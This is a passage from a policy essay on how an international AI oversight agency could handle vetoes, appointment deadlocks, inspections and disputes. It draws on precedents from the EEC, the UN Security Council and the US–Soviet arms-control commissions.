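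Disabling a large panel by blocking appointments takes time, however. Suppose seven people serve evenly staggered four-year terms and three must hear each case. One seat falls vacant about every seven months, and five must fall vacant before the panel stops working. A government that started blocking replacements would need between two and three years to stop the panel, roughly what the United States needed at the WTO, so it could not use this method against a finding it expected next month.

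A single director is more vulnerable to a veto than a panel of judges, because one objection at the end of one term is enough to leave the post vacant. Under the MIRI draft, a vacancy would also mean that nobody could tighten the limits in an emergency without waiting for the Council. That delay would favour any government that wanted looser limits.

The United States and China may not need a veto over the choice of an AI agency's director. Both belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose Board chooses its head by a two-thirds majority. A great power without a veto also has other ways to deal with a director it dislikes. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and threatened to withhold money. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

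Inspectors are easier to block than directors, because the country they inspect usually has a say. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. Grossi said this removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors working in Iran. Iran's agreement with the agency formally allowed this, and Iran did not have to refuse any particular inspection. An AI agency would be even more vulnerable to such objections. Few people can interpret the records of a large data centre, and many of those who can have worked for American or Chinese developers, so either government could plausibly accuse them of bias.

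Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspector counts as approved for a country unless that country objects in writing within 30 days, and it cannot reject members of a team once it has been told of their visit. If objections leave too few inspectors, the Director-General refers the problem to the Executive Council. An AI treaty could copy these rules and also cap the share of inspectors that any government may reject.

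### What should happen when members cannot agree

A fixed term with no rule for what happens when it ends gives the most power to a government that wants the post empty, because that government only has to wait. A longer, non-renewable term would not provide a successor, but it would make a director more independent in office. A Secretary-General who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the five governments that could refuse it, as the United States refused Boutros-Ghali. Pérez de Cuéllar recommended a single seven-year term for this reason. Governments discussed the idea in 2025 but did not adopt it.

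A treaty could instead keep the incumbent in office until a successor arrives, as happens with judges of the International Court of Justice. This prevents a gap, but a government that likes the incumbent can then veto every alternative. If the United States and China foresaw this, they would find it harder to agree on the first director, who might serve indefinitely. Lie's extension also shows that a director whom a great power rejects may hold the title without being able to do the work, and Guterres's refusal shows that an incumbent may not want to stay. Limiting the extension to six months or a year would reduce the problem of governments using vetoes to keep an incumbent in office, but would leave the post empty if the deadlock lasted longer.

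Automatic succession by a deputy is quicker and does not depend on the incumbent. The deputy must receive the director's full powers, including the power to issue emergency limits, or the agency would be in Cordier's position during the Congo crisis. The deputy's nationality also matters, because if the director were American and the deputy Chinese, China would gain from blocking the next director. A deputy from a third country, whom both governments had approved at the same time as the director, would give each less reason to prolong the vacancy.

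Only a fallback vote ends the deadlock. The International Court of Justice has one, which the permanent five accepted in 1945. The Security Council and the General Assembly elect judges separately, without a veto, and a candidate needs a majority in both. If they still disagree after three meetings, they can appoint a joint committee of six to propose a name. If that fails, the sitting judges fill the seat from among the candidates who received votes. States have never needed these last steps. In 2017, when the Assembly favoured an Indian judge and the Council a British one, Britain considered asking for the committee but then withdrew its candidate, which left it without a judge on the court for the first time.

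A council of two has no majority when its members disagree, so the MIRI draft would need another method. American employers and unions often choose an arbitrator from a list of seven names by striking names out in turn until one is left. The United States and China could do the same if they failed to agree on a director within, say, sixty days. Each could strike three people, which would let it exclude the candidates it most feared, but neither could keep the post empty. A government that refused to take part would forfeit its strikes.

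Both governments would have to trust whoever drew up the list. If each government named three people and a neutral official named the seventh, each would strike the other's three and the official would in effect choose the director. A standing scientific committee could draw up all seven names, provided neither government could stop the committee from forming by blocking appointments to it.

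## Vetoes and restraint that rest on political understandings

A government can gain a veto that its treaty does not grant if the other members become unwilling to outvote it, as France did in the European Economic Community in 1966. Since 2015, France has led an effort asking the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to promise not to use the veto the UN Charter gives them.

### France's empty chair

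From 1958 to the end of 1965, most decisions of the Community's Council of Ministers had to be unanimous, according to a 1973 article in the trade magazine Commercial Motor. From January 1966, the founding treaty would let a qualified majority decide many more of them. Of the six founding members, the three largest (France, West Germany and Italy) had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, would need 12 of the 17 votes, so France could not block one alone.

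President Charles de Gaulle opposed the change. He also opposed a plan to give the Commission and the European Parliament more power over the budget, according to CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* (2013). When talks on paying for the common farm policy broke down on 30 June 1965, France stopped attending the Council. The other five members kept meeting and twice appealed to France to return. De Gaulle, too, had reasons to settle. French farmers gained a great deal from the Community, and their discontent helped force him into a second round in the presidential election that December.

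The six foreign ministers met in Luxembourg in January 1966. France did not ask to amend the treaty. It wanted a political agreement that the Council would not take a majority vote if any member said the question was of vital importance to it. The other five would promise only to try hard for unanimity, and they insisted on keeping a majority vote as the last resort. CVCE's *Final Communiqué of the extraordinary session of the Council* (2013) reproduces the result, which has four points:

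1. Where "very important interests" are at stake, members will try, within a reasonable time, to find solutions that all of them can adopt.
2. France considers that the discussion must then continue until everyone agrees.
3. The six note that they disagree about what should happen if they cannot reach complete agreement.
4. This disagreement does not prevent the Community from resuming its work.

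The text therefore does not specify the default outcome, which was the only thing in dispute. CVCE's *The EEC’s majority-voting principle continues to be a matter of dispute*, a reprinted newspaper report, describes it as an "agreement to disagree". Pierre Werner, the Luxembourg prime minister who chaired the talks, called the statements declarations of political intent. The six did settle one practical matter in France's favour. They agreed to decide several pending farm questions, including milk, beef and sugar prices, by common consent.

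In practice France got most of what it had asked for. Ministers stopped calling votes even on minor subjects, partly because each government expected that it would one day want to avoid being outvoted. By 1974 the practice was so widespread that the heads of government, now nine, resolved to stop requiring unanimous consent for every decision. Governments rarely claimed the veto formally. Knowledge (XXG)'s *Luxembourg compromise*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, counts about ten claims between 1966 and 1981. The veto still slowed the Community for fifteen years, which makes it one of the clearest cases of a hidden veto.

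### When the claim failed and when it worked

Britain joined in 1973 and relied on the understanding, although a British minister told Parliament the next year that it was "not a treaty or a formal international agreement" (Hansard, 1974). In May 1982, when the ten-member Community was ready to raise farm prices, Britain tested the understanding by claiming a vital interest to block the increase. It had little objection to the prices themselves but wanted a better deal on its payments to the Community's budget.

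The Belgian chairman called a vote anyway. Britain, Denmark and Greece refused to take part, and the other seven adopted the increases. The seven had exactly the 45 votes out of 63 then needed for a qualified majority, so the British claim would have succeeded if any one of them had respected it. France voted with the majority, arguing that the understanding had never covered a member that objected to one thing in order to win another. Four weeks later a minister told the House of Commons that the compromise was "not a legal document" (Hansard, 1982).

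West Germany, which had helped to outvote Britain, claimed a veto of its own in June 1985 to stop a 1.8% cut in cereal prices. It had 10 votes and needed another 9 to block the required majority. Enough governments declined to vote, and the proposal failed, but the Commission then used its own powers over farm markets to bring in much the same cut.

Neither claim had legal force, but Germany's objection concerned the decision being considered, and more governments were willing to honour it. A veto of this kind works only if enough other governments help form a blocking minority, and the government invoking it cannot know until the vote whether they will. The habit of honouring such vetoes weakened further after the Single European Act extended majority voting, and in 1987 the Council changed its rules so that a simple majority of members could insist on a vote.

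### Emergency brakes in the European treaties

Later treaties made narrower versions of the French claim legally binding. Each version lets one government stop a majority vote and send the matter to the European Council, where the national leaders meet, but the versions handle deadlock differently.

| Rule | What the government must claim | If the leaders cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 understanding | "Very important interests" | The text records a disagreement |
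| Foreign policy | "Vital and stated reasons of national policy" | The proposal fails |
| Social security for people who move between countries | Harm to important aspects of its own system, such as its cost | The proposal fails, normally after four months |
| Criminal law | Harm to fundamental aspects of its own justice system | The proposal fails, but nine or more members may go ahead without the others |

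In foreign policy, a government's objection prevents the vote, and the matter goes to the leaders only if a qualified majority of ministers requests it. The government must state its reasons, but nobody is responsible for judging them. The criminal-law brake limits the damage most, since the other countries can adopt the law without the objector. That arrangement would suit an AI agency badly, because if nine countries tightened their training limits and the United States did not, the dangerous work could continue there.

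Most European Union foreign policy still requires unanimity, as do tax, the admission of members and the long-term budget. In February 2026 Hungary held up new sanctions on Russia and a €90 billion loan to Ukraine because Russian oil had stopped reaching it through a pipeline across Ukraine. Britain had used the same tactic in 1982, but Hungary had a treaty right to veto, so the other members could not outvote it. Leaders can move much of foreign policy to majority voting without amending the treaties, but only if they agree unanimously.

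Members have had more success changing the default. Until December 2025, the freeze on Russia's central-bank assets in the EU lapsed every six months unless all 27 governments renewed it, so any one of them could end it by refusing. That month, a qualified majority used emergency economic powers to adopt a freeze that has no end date and that no government can end alone, with Hungary and Slovakia voting against it.

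### Promises not to use the veto

The permanent members' right to veto Security Council decisions is beyond dispute. Reformers cannot amend the Charter, so they have asked these members to restrain their use of the veto. Two promises of restraint date from 2015.

The first is a political declaration by France and Mexico. It supports a "collective and voluntary agreement" under which the permanent five would refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocities, meaning genocide, crimes against humanity and large-scale war crimes. No such agreement exists yet, but France has already made the promise on its own, as the French Foreign Ministry's *UN* (2025) notes.

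The second is a code of conduct written by a group of small and medium-sized states. Any UN member can sign it, and more than 120 have, including France and Britain. Signatories promise to support timely and decisive Council action against the same crimes, and not to vote against "a credible draft resolution" to prevent or end them. The code therefore covers elected members' votes as well as vetoes.

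Support for the French and Mexican declaration grew slowly and then quickly. It had about 75 backers in October 2015, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Dislikes French Appeal to Limit Use of UN Veto* (2015), and 107 in March 2025. On 21 September 2026 Britain became the 128th backer, and the second permanent member to join, after France. Update Me's *Reino Unido respalda propuesta de México y Francia sobre veto en ONU* (2026) cites a joint statement by the two sponsors that 21 countries had joined within four months. *France says 11 more countries back limiting vetoes at UN Security Council* reported in May that France wanted 129 backers, two-thirds of the UN's members, before putting a resolution to the General Assembly. allAfrica (2026) pointed out that the Assembly's approval would not bind anyone.

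Britain's accession changed little, because Britain had accepted much the same duty under the code eleven years earlier. Neither Britain nor France has cast a veto since 1989. The United States, Russia and China, which have not joined the declaration, have cast every veto since its launch, including Russian vetoes on Syria and American vetoes on Gaza. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on protecting civilians in Sudan that the other fourteen members, including China, supported.

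Nobody has broken the promise, but there is no known case of a state keeping it against its own interests. It may have removed one or two hidden vetoes, if sponsors of a draft on a French-speaking African country no longer feared a French objection, but that would be very hard to detect.

### Why the promises are weak, and what they might still do

A weakness of the code is that the governments most likely to veto do not sign it. Even if they did, they could deny that its promise applied, because each signatory judges for itself whether the crimes are happening and whether a draft resolution is "credible". Russia disputed that Syria's government was responsible for chemical attacks, and the United States has rejected the charge that Israel committed genocide in Gaza. A government can accept that atrocities are taking place and still say that the draft would make them worse.

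In 2013 France's foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, suggested that the Secretary-General should decide whether the crimes were occurring, at the request of at least fifty states. That would have taken the judgment away from the vetoing government, but given it to an official whom the five permanent members can refuse to reappoint. Fabius also exempted cases in which a permanent member's vital national interests were at stake. The exemption might have attracted the other powers, but each could have claimed it in the cases it cared about most.

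Supporters reply that even an unenforceable promise can make a veto more politically damaging. The US record on Gaza gives this some support. The United States vetoed three drafts on the war between October 2023 and February 2024, then abstained in March, which let a demand for a ceasefire pass. Criticism at the UN was probably one reason for the abstention, along with pressure from American voters and Washington's own differences with Israel. But the United States had made no pledge, and it resumed vetoing drafts on Gaza that November.

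### A debate after every veto

The General Assembly tried to increase the political pressure against every veto in April 2022, when it adopted resolution 76/262, an effort led by Liechtenstein, without a vote. The Assembly now meets within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. The vetoing government may speak first but does not have to speak. The Assembly can't overturn the veto, and its president sends the Council a summary of the discussion, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

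*L'Assemblée générale de l'ONU se penche sur le veto russe* (Moutawakil, 2026) reports that vetoes had triggered the procedure fifteen times by November 2026. The counts show no sign of restraint. In November 2024 the Assembly's president expressed concern that vetoes had become more common since the rule began, according to the United Nations. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza produced most of the increase, and there might have been even more vetoes without the rule, so the increase does not prove that the rule had no effect.

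The debates produce explanations, but these are often of little use. After the Iran veto of September 2026, China's representative told the Assembly that his country had voted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", and blamed the United States for leaving the nuclear agreement. The Assembly debated Western Sahara on 10 and 11 November, when the peacekeeping mission that Russia's veto had ended was already closing. Gaston (2026), in *Beyond the Veto*, argues that the Assembly should use such debates to preserve some of a mission's work under its own authority. That would give them a practical purpose. At present, the only consequence they have for a great power is two days of criticism.

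### A vital-interest claim in an AI agency

The European history suggests that great-power vetoes could emerge in practice even if an AI treaty left them out. If the United States or China boycotted the agency after losing a vote, the other members might quietly stop outvoting it to bring it back. Either country would have more leverage than France did, because it has much better alternatives to membership. An agency whose treaty provides for majority rule could then be operating by unanimity within a year, probably with a veto for every member.

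A treaty could accommodate this pressure by letting governments formally object to a decision, within limits. Suppose a majority of the agency's council voted to lower the ceiling on training runs. A government that believed the decision threatened a vital interest could suspend it for thirty days by giving written reasons, while the heads of government tried to settle the matter. If they failed, the council would vote again and the result would stand.

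The reasons should have to concern the decision itself, so that a government could not hold up a training limit to win a concession on tariffs. The government should also propose an alternative. sakharov.fr's campaign text *Stop Russia’s War Against Ukraine and Restore the UN’s Capacity* asks for something similar from states that use the veto in the Security Council. Some reasons would be secret, and a government could share those with a small group of cleared officials from other members. The other governments would still have to judge whether the claim was sincere, as governments did in 1982 and 1985.

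The time limit matters more for AI than it did for farm prices. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as the MIRI draft estimates, a thirty-day suspension would in effect raise an old ceiling by about 9%, and a four-month suspension, the period in the European brakes, would raise it by about 44%. Thirty days would be far too long to delay an inspection of a suspected training run, so the claim should either not apply to inspections or expire within hours.

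The United States and China would probably not accept this procedure in place of a veto over the decisions they fear most, since they could still lose the second vote. The US Senate would have particular reason to distrust an unwritten understanding that other members would respect a US claim, given what happened to Britain. The procedure would not help a council of two. In a larger council, it is more promising for budgets, appointments and other matters on which the two governments might not insist on a veto.

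### A pledge for declared emergencies

If the two governments got vetoes, they could promise not to use them against temporary safety measures in an emergency. In the MIRI draft, such a pledge would most obviously apply to the Council's vote on whether to keep an emergency limit beyond thirty days. Each government could promise to approve one renewal unless it published technical evidence that the danger had passed.

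The dispute would then be over whether an emergency existed. If both governments had to agree that one did, either could avoid its promise of restraint by refusing, much as a permanent member of the Security Council could use the double veto to protect its ordinary veto. A better trigger would be a finding by the agency's technical staff that one of a few listed events had occurred, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory or a training run passing the ceiling. The list would miss some unforeseen dangers, but it would leave less to argue about than the word "emergency".

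The pledge should cover only measures that members can undo, such as pausing a run and preserving its records, because a government would be far more likely to break a pledge that covered penalties or handing a model to outsiders. This pledge might be stronger than the one on atrocities because it would be reciprocal. France and Britain gave up vetoes they were not using and got nothing in return from the other three permanent members, whereas the United States and China would each be giving up a veto that the other feared. Each could withdraw its own pledge if the other cheated. That threat would be a much weaker deterrent in the worst case, when a government believed that a few more weeks of training would put it permanently ahead.

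## Bodies that act only when two rivals agree: the US–Soviet commissions

For almost fifty years, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, supervised their nuclear arms treaties through joint commissions. Each commission began with two members and could act only if both agreed. The two-member council in the MIRI draft would work the same way, so these commissions are the closest evidence of how it might perform.

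### How the first commission worked

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. That December they set up the Standing Consultative Commission to oversee both. Under their *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), each side appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many staff as it wanted. The commission met at least twice a year in Geneva, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

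The commissioners could discuss suspected violations, ambiguous situations, ways to dismantle weapons, amendments and further limits, but they could not order anything. The regulations of the Standing Consultative Commission are nine short paragraphs long and contain no voting rule, arbitrator or deadline. The commissioners took turns as chair, but the chair had no casting vote. If they disagreed, the treaty stayed as it was and each government kept its own interpretation of it.

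The commissioners also decided little themselves. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the president approved the American commissioner's instructions and chose which questions to raise.

The meetings were private, and the commission could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) records a closed hearing at which the American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, told senators that privacy made the exchanges candid. A government could ask about a suspicious site without outsiders concluding that the treaty was collapsing. Graybeal added that, under the negotiating record, the US government could still publish if it thought that necessary.

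### Questions the commissioners settled

By 1979 the United States had raised eight questions about Soviet compliance. One concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence missile. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing air-defence equipment against long-range missiles, because such tests could help turn permitted aircraft defences into forbidden missile defences. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence picked up signals suggesting that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles in flight.

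According to a Pentagon paper attached to Connor's White House memorandum *SALT Compliance* (1976), the United States raised the radar tracking in February 1975. The Soviet side replied that spring that the radar was only taking measurements during missile tests, which the treaty allowed. By then American monitors had detected no such tracking since late February, and in April the United States said it was willing to close the matter, although the Soviet Union had admitted nothing. Graybeal cited the case as evidence that a government could raise a sensitive question without revealing its intelligence sources. The two governments also worked out agreed statements on grey areas such as "testing in ABM mode", according to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000).

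The commission could also arrange a remedy. The Soviet Union could put more missiles on submarines only if it dismantled older launchers. In early 1976 it fell behind on dismantling 41 of them and admitted this before the United States could complain. It promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more of the new submarines begin sea trials until then. It kept both promises. After the Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos hid the silos from satellites, the United States made the shelters almost 50% smaller in 1977.

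In each case the accused government could end the dispute without giving up much. The dispute over the SS-19, a new Soviet missile, was harder to settle. The missile had about 50% more volume than the SS-11, an earlier light missile, and the United States thought that any missile that much larger should count as "heavy". But Soviet negotiators had refused to define a heavy missile in 1972, so the commissioners had no agreed rule to apply. They left the question to the negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, who agreed on a definition in 1979, although that treaty never took effect.

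### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood far inland and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty permitted.

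Soviet officials knew the complaint was sound. Katayev (1986), who worked on arms control for the Communist Party leadership, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. But by August 1988 the United States had been pressing the matter in the commission and elsewhere for more than five years without success, according to the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988).

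Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, called the commission "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and said that the real problem was violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported considerable support within the administration for scrapping it. Perle's description fits the record, but the administration had given the commission little chance. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* finds that the administration heavily played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985.

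A tie-breaking vote might have produced an early finding against the Soviet Union, but it could not have forced Moscow to dismantle the radar. The United States had more leverage outside the commission, where it refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle it if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The United States called Soviet conditions unacceptable. Nitze and Timbie's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* records that the foreign ministers were by then discussing the terms directly. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation.

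### From regular meetings to none

Three later treaties set up similar commissions.

| Commission | Treaty | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement, 1972 | The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Special Verification Commission | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | The United States left the treaty in 2019 |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | START, 1991 | The treaty expired in 2009 |
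| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START, 2010 | It last met in 2021, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2013 the United States complained that Russia was developing one. The treaty's commission did not meet between 2003 and November 2016, according to Tabirian (2016) in *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week*. When it did meet, the two sides made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. In December 2017 the United States reportedly gave Russia the missile's serial number and the date and place of a launch. Russia replied that its tests were lawful, the Carnegie Moscow Center reported. As at Krasnoyarsk, the accused government denied a serious violation and the commission could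 go no further.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. Its commission did useful routine work for a decade. Each year it decided how many missile launches, up to five, the two countries would exchange flight data on. The U.S. State Department's *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013) reports one such decision. According to the department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), the commissioners could also change technical procedures without further US Senate approval, provided the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations.

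The commission held its last session in October 2021. Either government could call another session but could not make the other attend. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach of the treaty for refusing inspections and meetings. Russia suspended its participation the next month, and Wasil and colleagues report that President Putin's main reason was Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

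No comparable body has replaced it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months ended in August, Kommersant (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). China has resisted a three-way treaty, and *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (Outlook India, 2026) cites China's smaller arsenal. Trump, Xi and Putin did agree in Shenzhen in November that nuclear risks need to be reduced, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal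 Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

### Why each side could accept the other's veto

Each government monitored the other with its own satellites and other remote sensors rather than relying on the commission. The ABM Treaty forbade both to interfere with these sensors or deliberately hide weapons from them, as NTI explains. Graybeal recalled that in about 1966 American planners turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers because satellites could monitor launchers more easily.

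Each side could also respond to a violation on its own. *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, which Powell sent Reagan in July 1988, set out the legal position. The United States could already take any military step that the ABM Treaty allowed. If it declared a "material breach", meaning a violation of something essential to the treaty, it could also suspend some or all of the treaty's provisions. But no agency wanted to suspend anything, and none had a specific response in mind. The violation had lasted for years without putting the United States in urgent danger, because the radar was unfinished, such radars take years to build, and each country had thousands of warheads with which to retaliate.

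Either side could also withdraw from the ABM Treaty on six months' notice, which the United States gave in December 2001. A veto in the commission could therefore block a joint finding, but the other government kept its own evidence and could still act to protect itself.

### Whether AI training meets the same conditions

Satellites can find a large data centre from its construction, cooling equipment and power supply, but they cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one because they cannot detect what the chips are computing. The drafters of an AI treaty could follow the planners of the 1960s and limit things that satellites can observe, such as the size of data centres. But that would also restrict much harmless computing, and better algorithms would let developers do more within the same buildings. Sealed usage meters on the chips would help if the treaty forbade governments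 to tamper with them, although both governments would first have to trust the meters.

Speed is a bigger difference. Under the U.S. and Soviet governments' *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, a government accused in an urgent complaint had seven days to reply and could delay the START commission's special session by up to ten days. The session could then last thirty days. By the MIRI draft's figures, a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100 chips could do about 34 times the permitted computation in the last forty of those days. A dispute as long as the one over Krasnoyarsk would be far worse, because at the draft's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a fixed ceiling on computation would in effect rise 243-fold in five years.

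A government would also find it harder to protect itself. The United States could answer new Soviet missiles with its own and leave both countries deterred, but answering a forbidden training run with another would create a second dangerous system. The United States could cut off China's supply of advanced chips, and China could not easily make the same threat. Withdrawing from the agreement would be just as easy legally but might come too late, because the rival would already have its model. Satellites could confirm that the Soviet Union had demolished a radar, but nobody could be sure that a developer had deleted every copy of a model.

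The old conditions therefore hold reasonably well for building new data centres, which is slow and visible, but badly for what developers do with the chips they already have. A US–Chinese commission might handle disputes about construction by discussion alone. For disputes about how chips are used, the treaty would need to pause the suspected activity while the two governments talked. The 1976 ban on new submarine trials is a small precedent, but the Soviet Union agreed to it. An AI treaty could make the pause automatic when either government requested it, and limit each to a few requests a year so that it could not keep shutting down its rival's lawful work.

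The two governments might also stop meeting over a dispute unrelated to AI. In July 2024 China suspended arms-control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, much as Russia had cited Ukraine. Data exchanges and inspections should therefore continue on a fixed schedule whether or not the commission meets, although a government determined to stop them still could.

### Two members or more

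A body with two members can keep secrets more easily than one with twenty, which matters if its members must discuss intelligence sources and companies' designs. But it can still be slow, especially if the two want very different things. The United States first asked about a group of unusual Soviet silos in June 1973 and closed the matter only in early 1977, after concluding that they were command posts rather than missile launchers.

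Other countries would share the danger from a failed agreement but would learn only what the two members chose to tell them. Under New START, the commission's discussions were confidential, but its written agreements were public unless both sides decided otherwise. A similar rule would partly address the problem by letting other governments see the rules and object to them, though they would still have no part in writing them.

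Countries that make essential chips or equipment have a stronger claim to a seat, because the agreement would need their help. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. A treaty between only the United States and China would not bind any of these suppliers. The United States might obtain sales records through its alliances, as it obtained Dutch and Japanese limits on exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. But China would then depend on US allies for the data it used to check US compliance.

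The START commission grew from two members to five after the Soviet Union broke up, because strategic weapons remained in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as Russia. The United States and any one of the others could sign an agreement. The remaining members then had thirty days to accept it or object, and silence normally counted as consent. The signatories could agree to observe it in the meantime if it did not alter anyone's rights or obligations under the treaty. But it took full effect only when all five had consented, so each new member had a veto.

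In a narrower version for an AI agency, the United States and China could adopt a technical change and apply it at once, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have thirty days to object if it affected their companies. Those three would have no vote on inspections in American or Chinese data centres. This would protect the suppliers without giving them power over matters where they have no special role.

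China would not accept Taiwan as a member. A body with only the United States and China avoids this dispute, which is probably the best practical reason to start with those two. The agency would still need TSMC's records, but it could seek them through a contract with the company, which would not require China to recognise Taiwan's government.

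## Why vetoes outlast the power that earned them, and how they can expire

The vetoes in the American and Soviet commissions ended when their treaties did. Those in the UN Charter have no end date, and any of the five states that hold them can block their removal. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members must vote for an amendment, and two-thirds of all UN members, including the five permanent Security Council members, must then ratify it.

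### What has changed since 1945

UN members have enlarged the Security Council once. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats, raising the total from eleven to fifteen. Sharei points out in *Reviving Article 109* that four of the permanent five did not support this. France and the Soviet Union voted against, the United States and Britain abstained, and only China, then represented by Taiwan's government, voted in favour. Yet all five had ratified the change by 31 August 1965, when it took effect. The US Senate approved it by 71 votes to none.

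Sharei concludes that a great power's opposition in New York need not last until ratification. By 1965, UN membership had more than doubled, and a superpower that held out alone would have lost standing with the new members. Sharei's reading of that case is fair, but the amendment took very little power from the five permanent members. Before it, a decision needed seven votes out of eleven, so the five could pass one with the help of two elected members. Afterwards they needed the help of four. Elected members gained some influence, but each permanent member could still block as much as before.

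Two of the five permanent seats have also passed to different governments without a Charter amendment, one after a revolution and the other after a state's collapse. Article 23 still lists "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics". In October 1971 the General Assembly voted 76 to 35 to recognise the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative. No veto applied because the question was who represented an existing member. In December 1991 Boris Yeltsin informed the Secretary-General that Russia was continuing the Soviet Union's membership, and no government formally objected. Russia had only about half of the Soviet population but kept the whole veto, because the Charter does not adjust a permanent member's veto when its power declines.

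Sharei puts the five countries' share of the world's population at more than 50% in 1945 and 26% today. The first figure must include the British and French colonies, since without them it would be about 40%. The five were a tenth of the UN's 51 original members and are less than 3% of its 193 members today. Britain and France together produced roughly a tenth of the world's output in 1950 and produce about 4% now, adjusted for differences in prices. Over the same period India's share rose from about 4% to about 8%, and China's from under 5% to nearly a fifth. China's seat is therefore easier to justify by economic weight than in 1945, and the British and French seats are much harder.

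### Two plans that failed

In March 1997 the General Assembly's president, Razali Ismail of Malaysia, proposed expanding the Security Council to 24 members by adding five permanent members without vetoes and four elected members. A conference would have reviewed the change after ten years. Italy, Pakistan and other medium-sized countries feared that regional rivals would win the permanent seats, and the plan never reached a vote.

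In 2005 the Group of Four (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan) proposed adding six permanent seats and four elected ones to the UN Security Council. They offered not to use a veto until a review fifteen years later. The African Union wanted vetoes for its permanent seats from the start, and an Italian-led group wanted to add only elected seats. Each camp circulated its own draft, and none came to a vote. China campaigned against a seat for Japan, and the United States also opposed the Group of Four's plan.

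The 1963 plan created seats that almost any country could hope to win from time to time. The 1997 and 2005 plans would have given a few countries a permanent advantage over their neighbours, so the other members could not agree among themselves, and no permanent member ever had to refuse ratification.

### The talks in 2026

Governments have been negotiating Security Council reform in the present format since 2009. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, they recognised an urgent need to make the Council more representative. According to a paper by the chairs of the talks, published by the United Nations (2025), the Pact gave negotiators a mandate to develop a "consolidated model" from states' proposals. The Pact set no deadline. The United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council* lists meetings in every month of the first half of 2026 except March. IANS's *India decries UNSC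 reform held hostage by small group* (2026) reports that on 28 July, after seventeen annual cycles, the General Assembly again carried the talks over to its next session.

The camps have moved little since 2005. In May 2026 the Group of Four repeated its offer not to use the veto until a fifteen-year review, according to a United Nations transcript. The Italian-led group, now called Uniting for Consensus, still wants only elected seats and would rather abolish the veto than extend it. African governments want a council of at least 26 members. Morocco restated their demand for at least two permanent seats, with a veto "should it be retained", according to another United Nations transcript. African leaders pressed for permanent seats again at the General Assembly in September, as ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026) reported.

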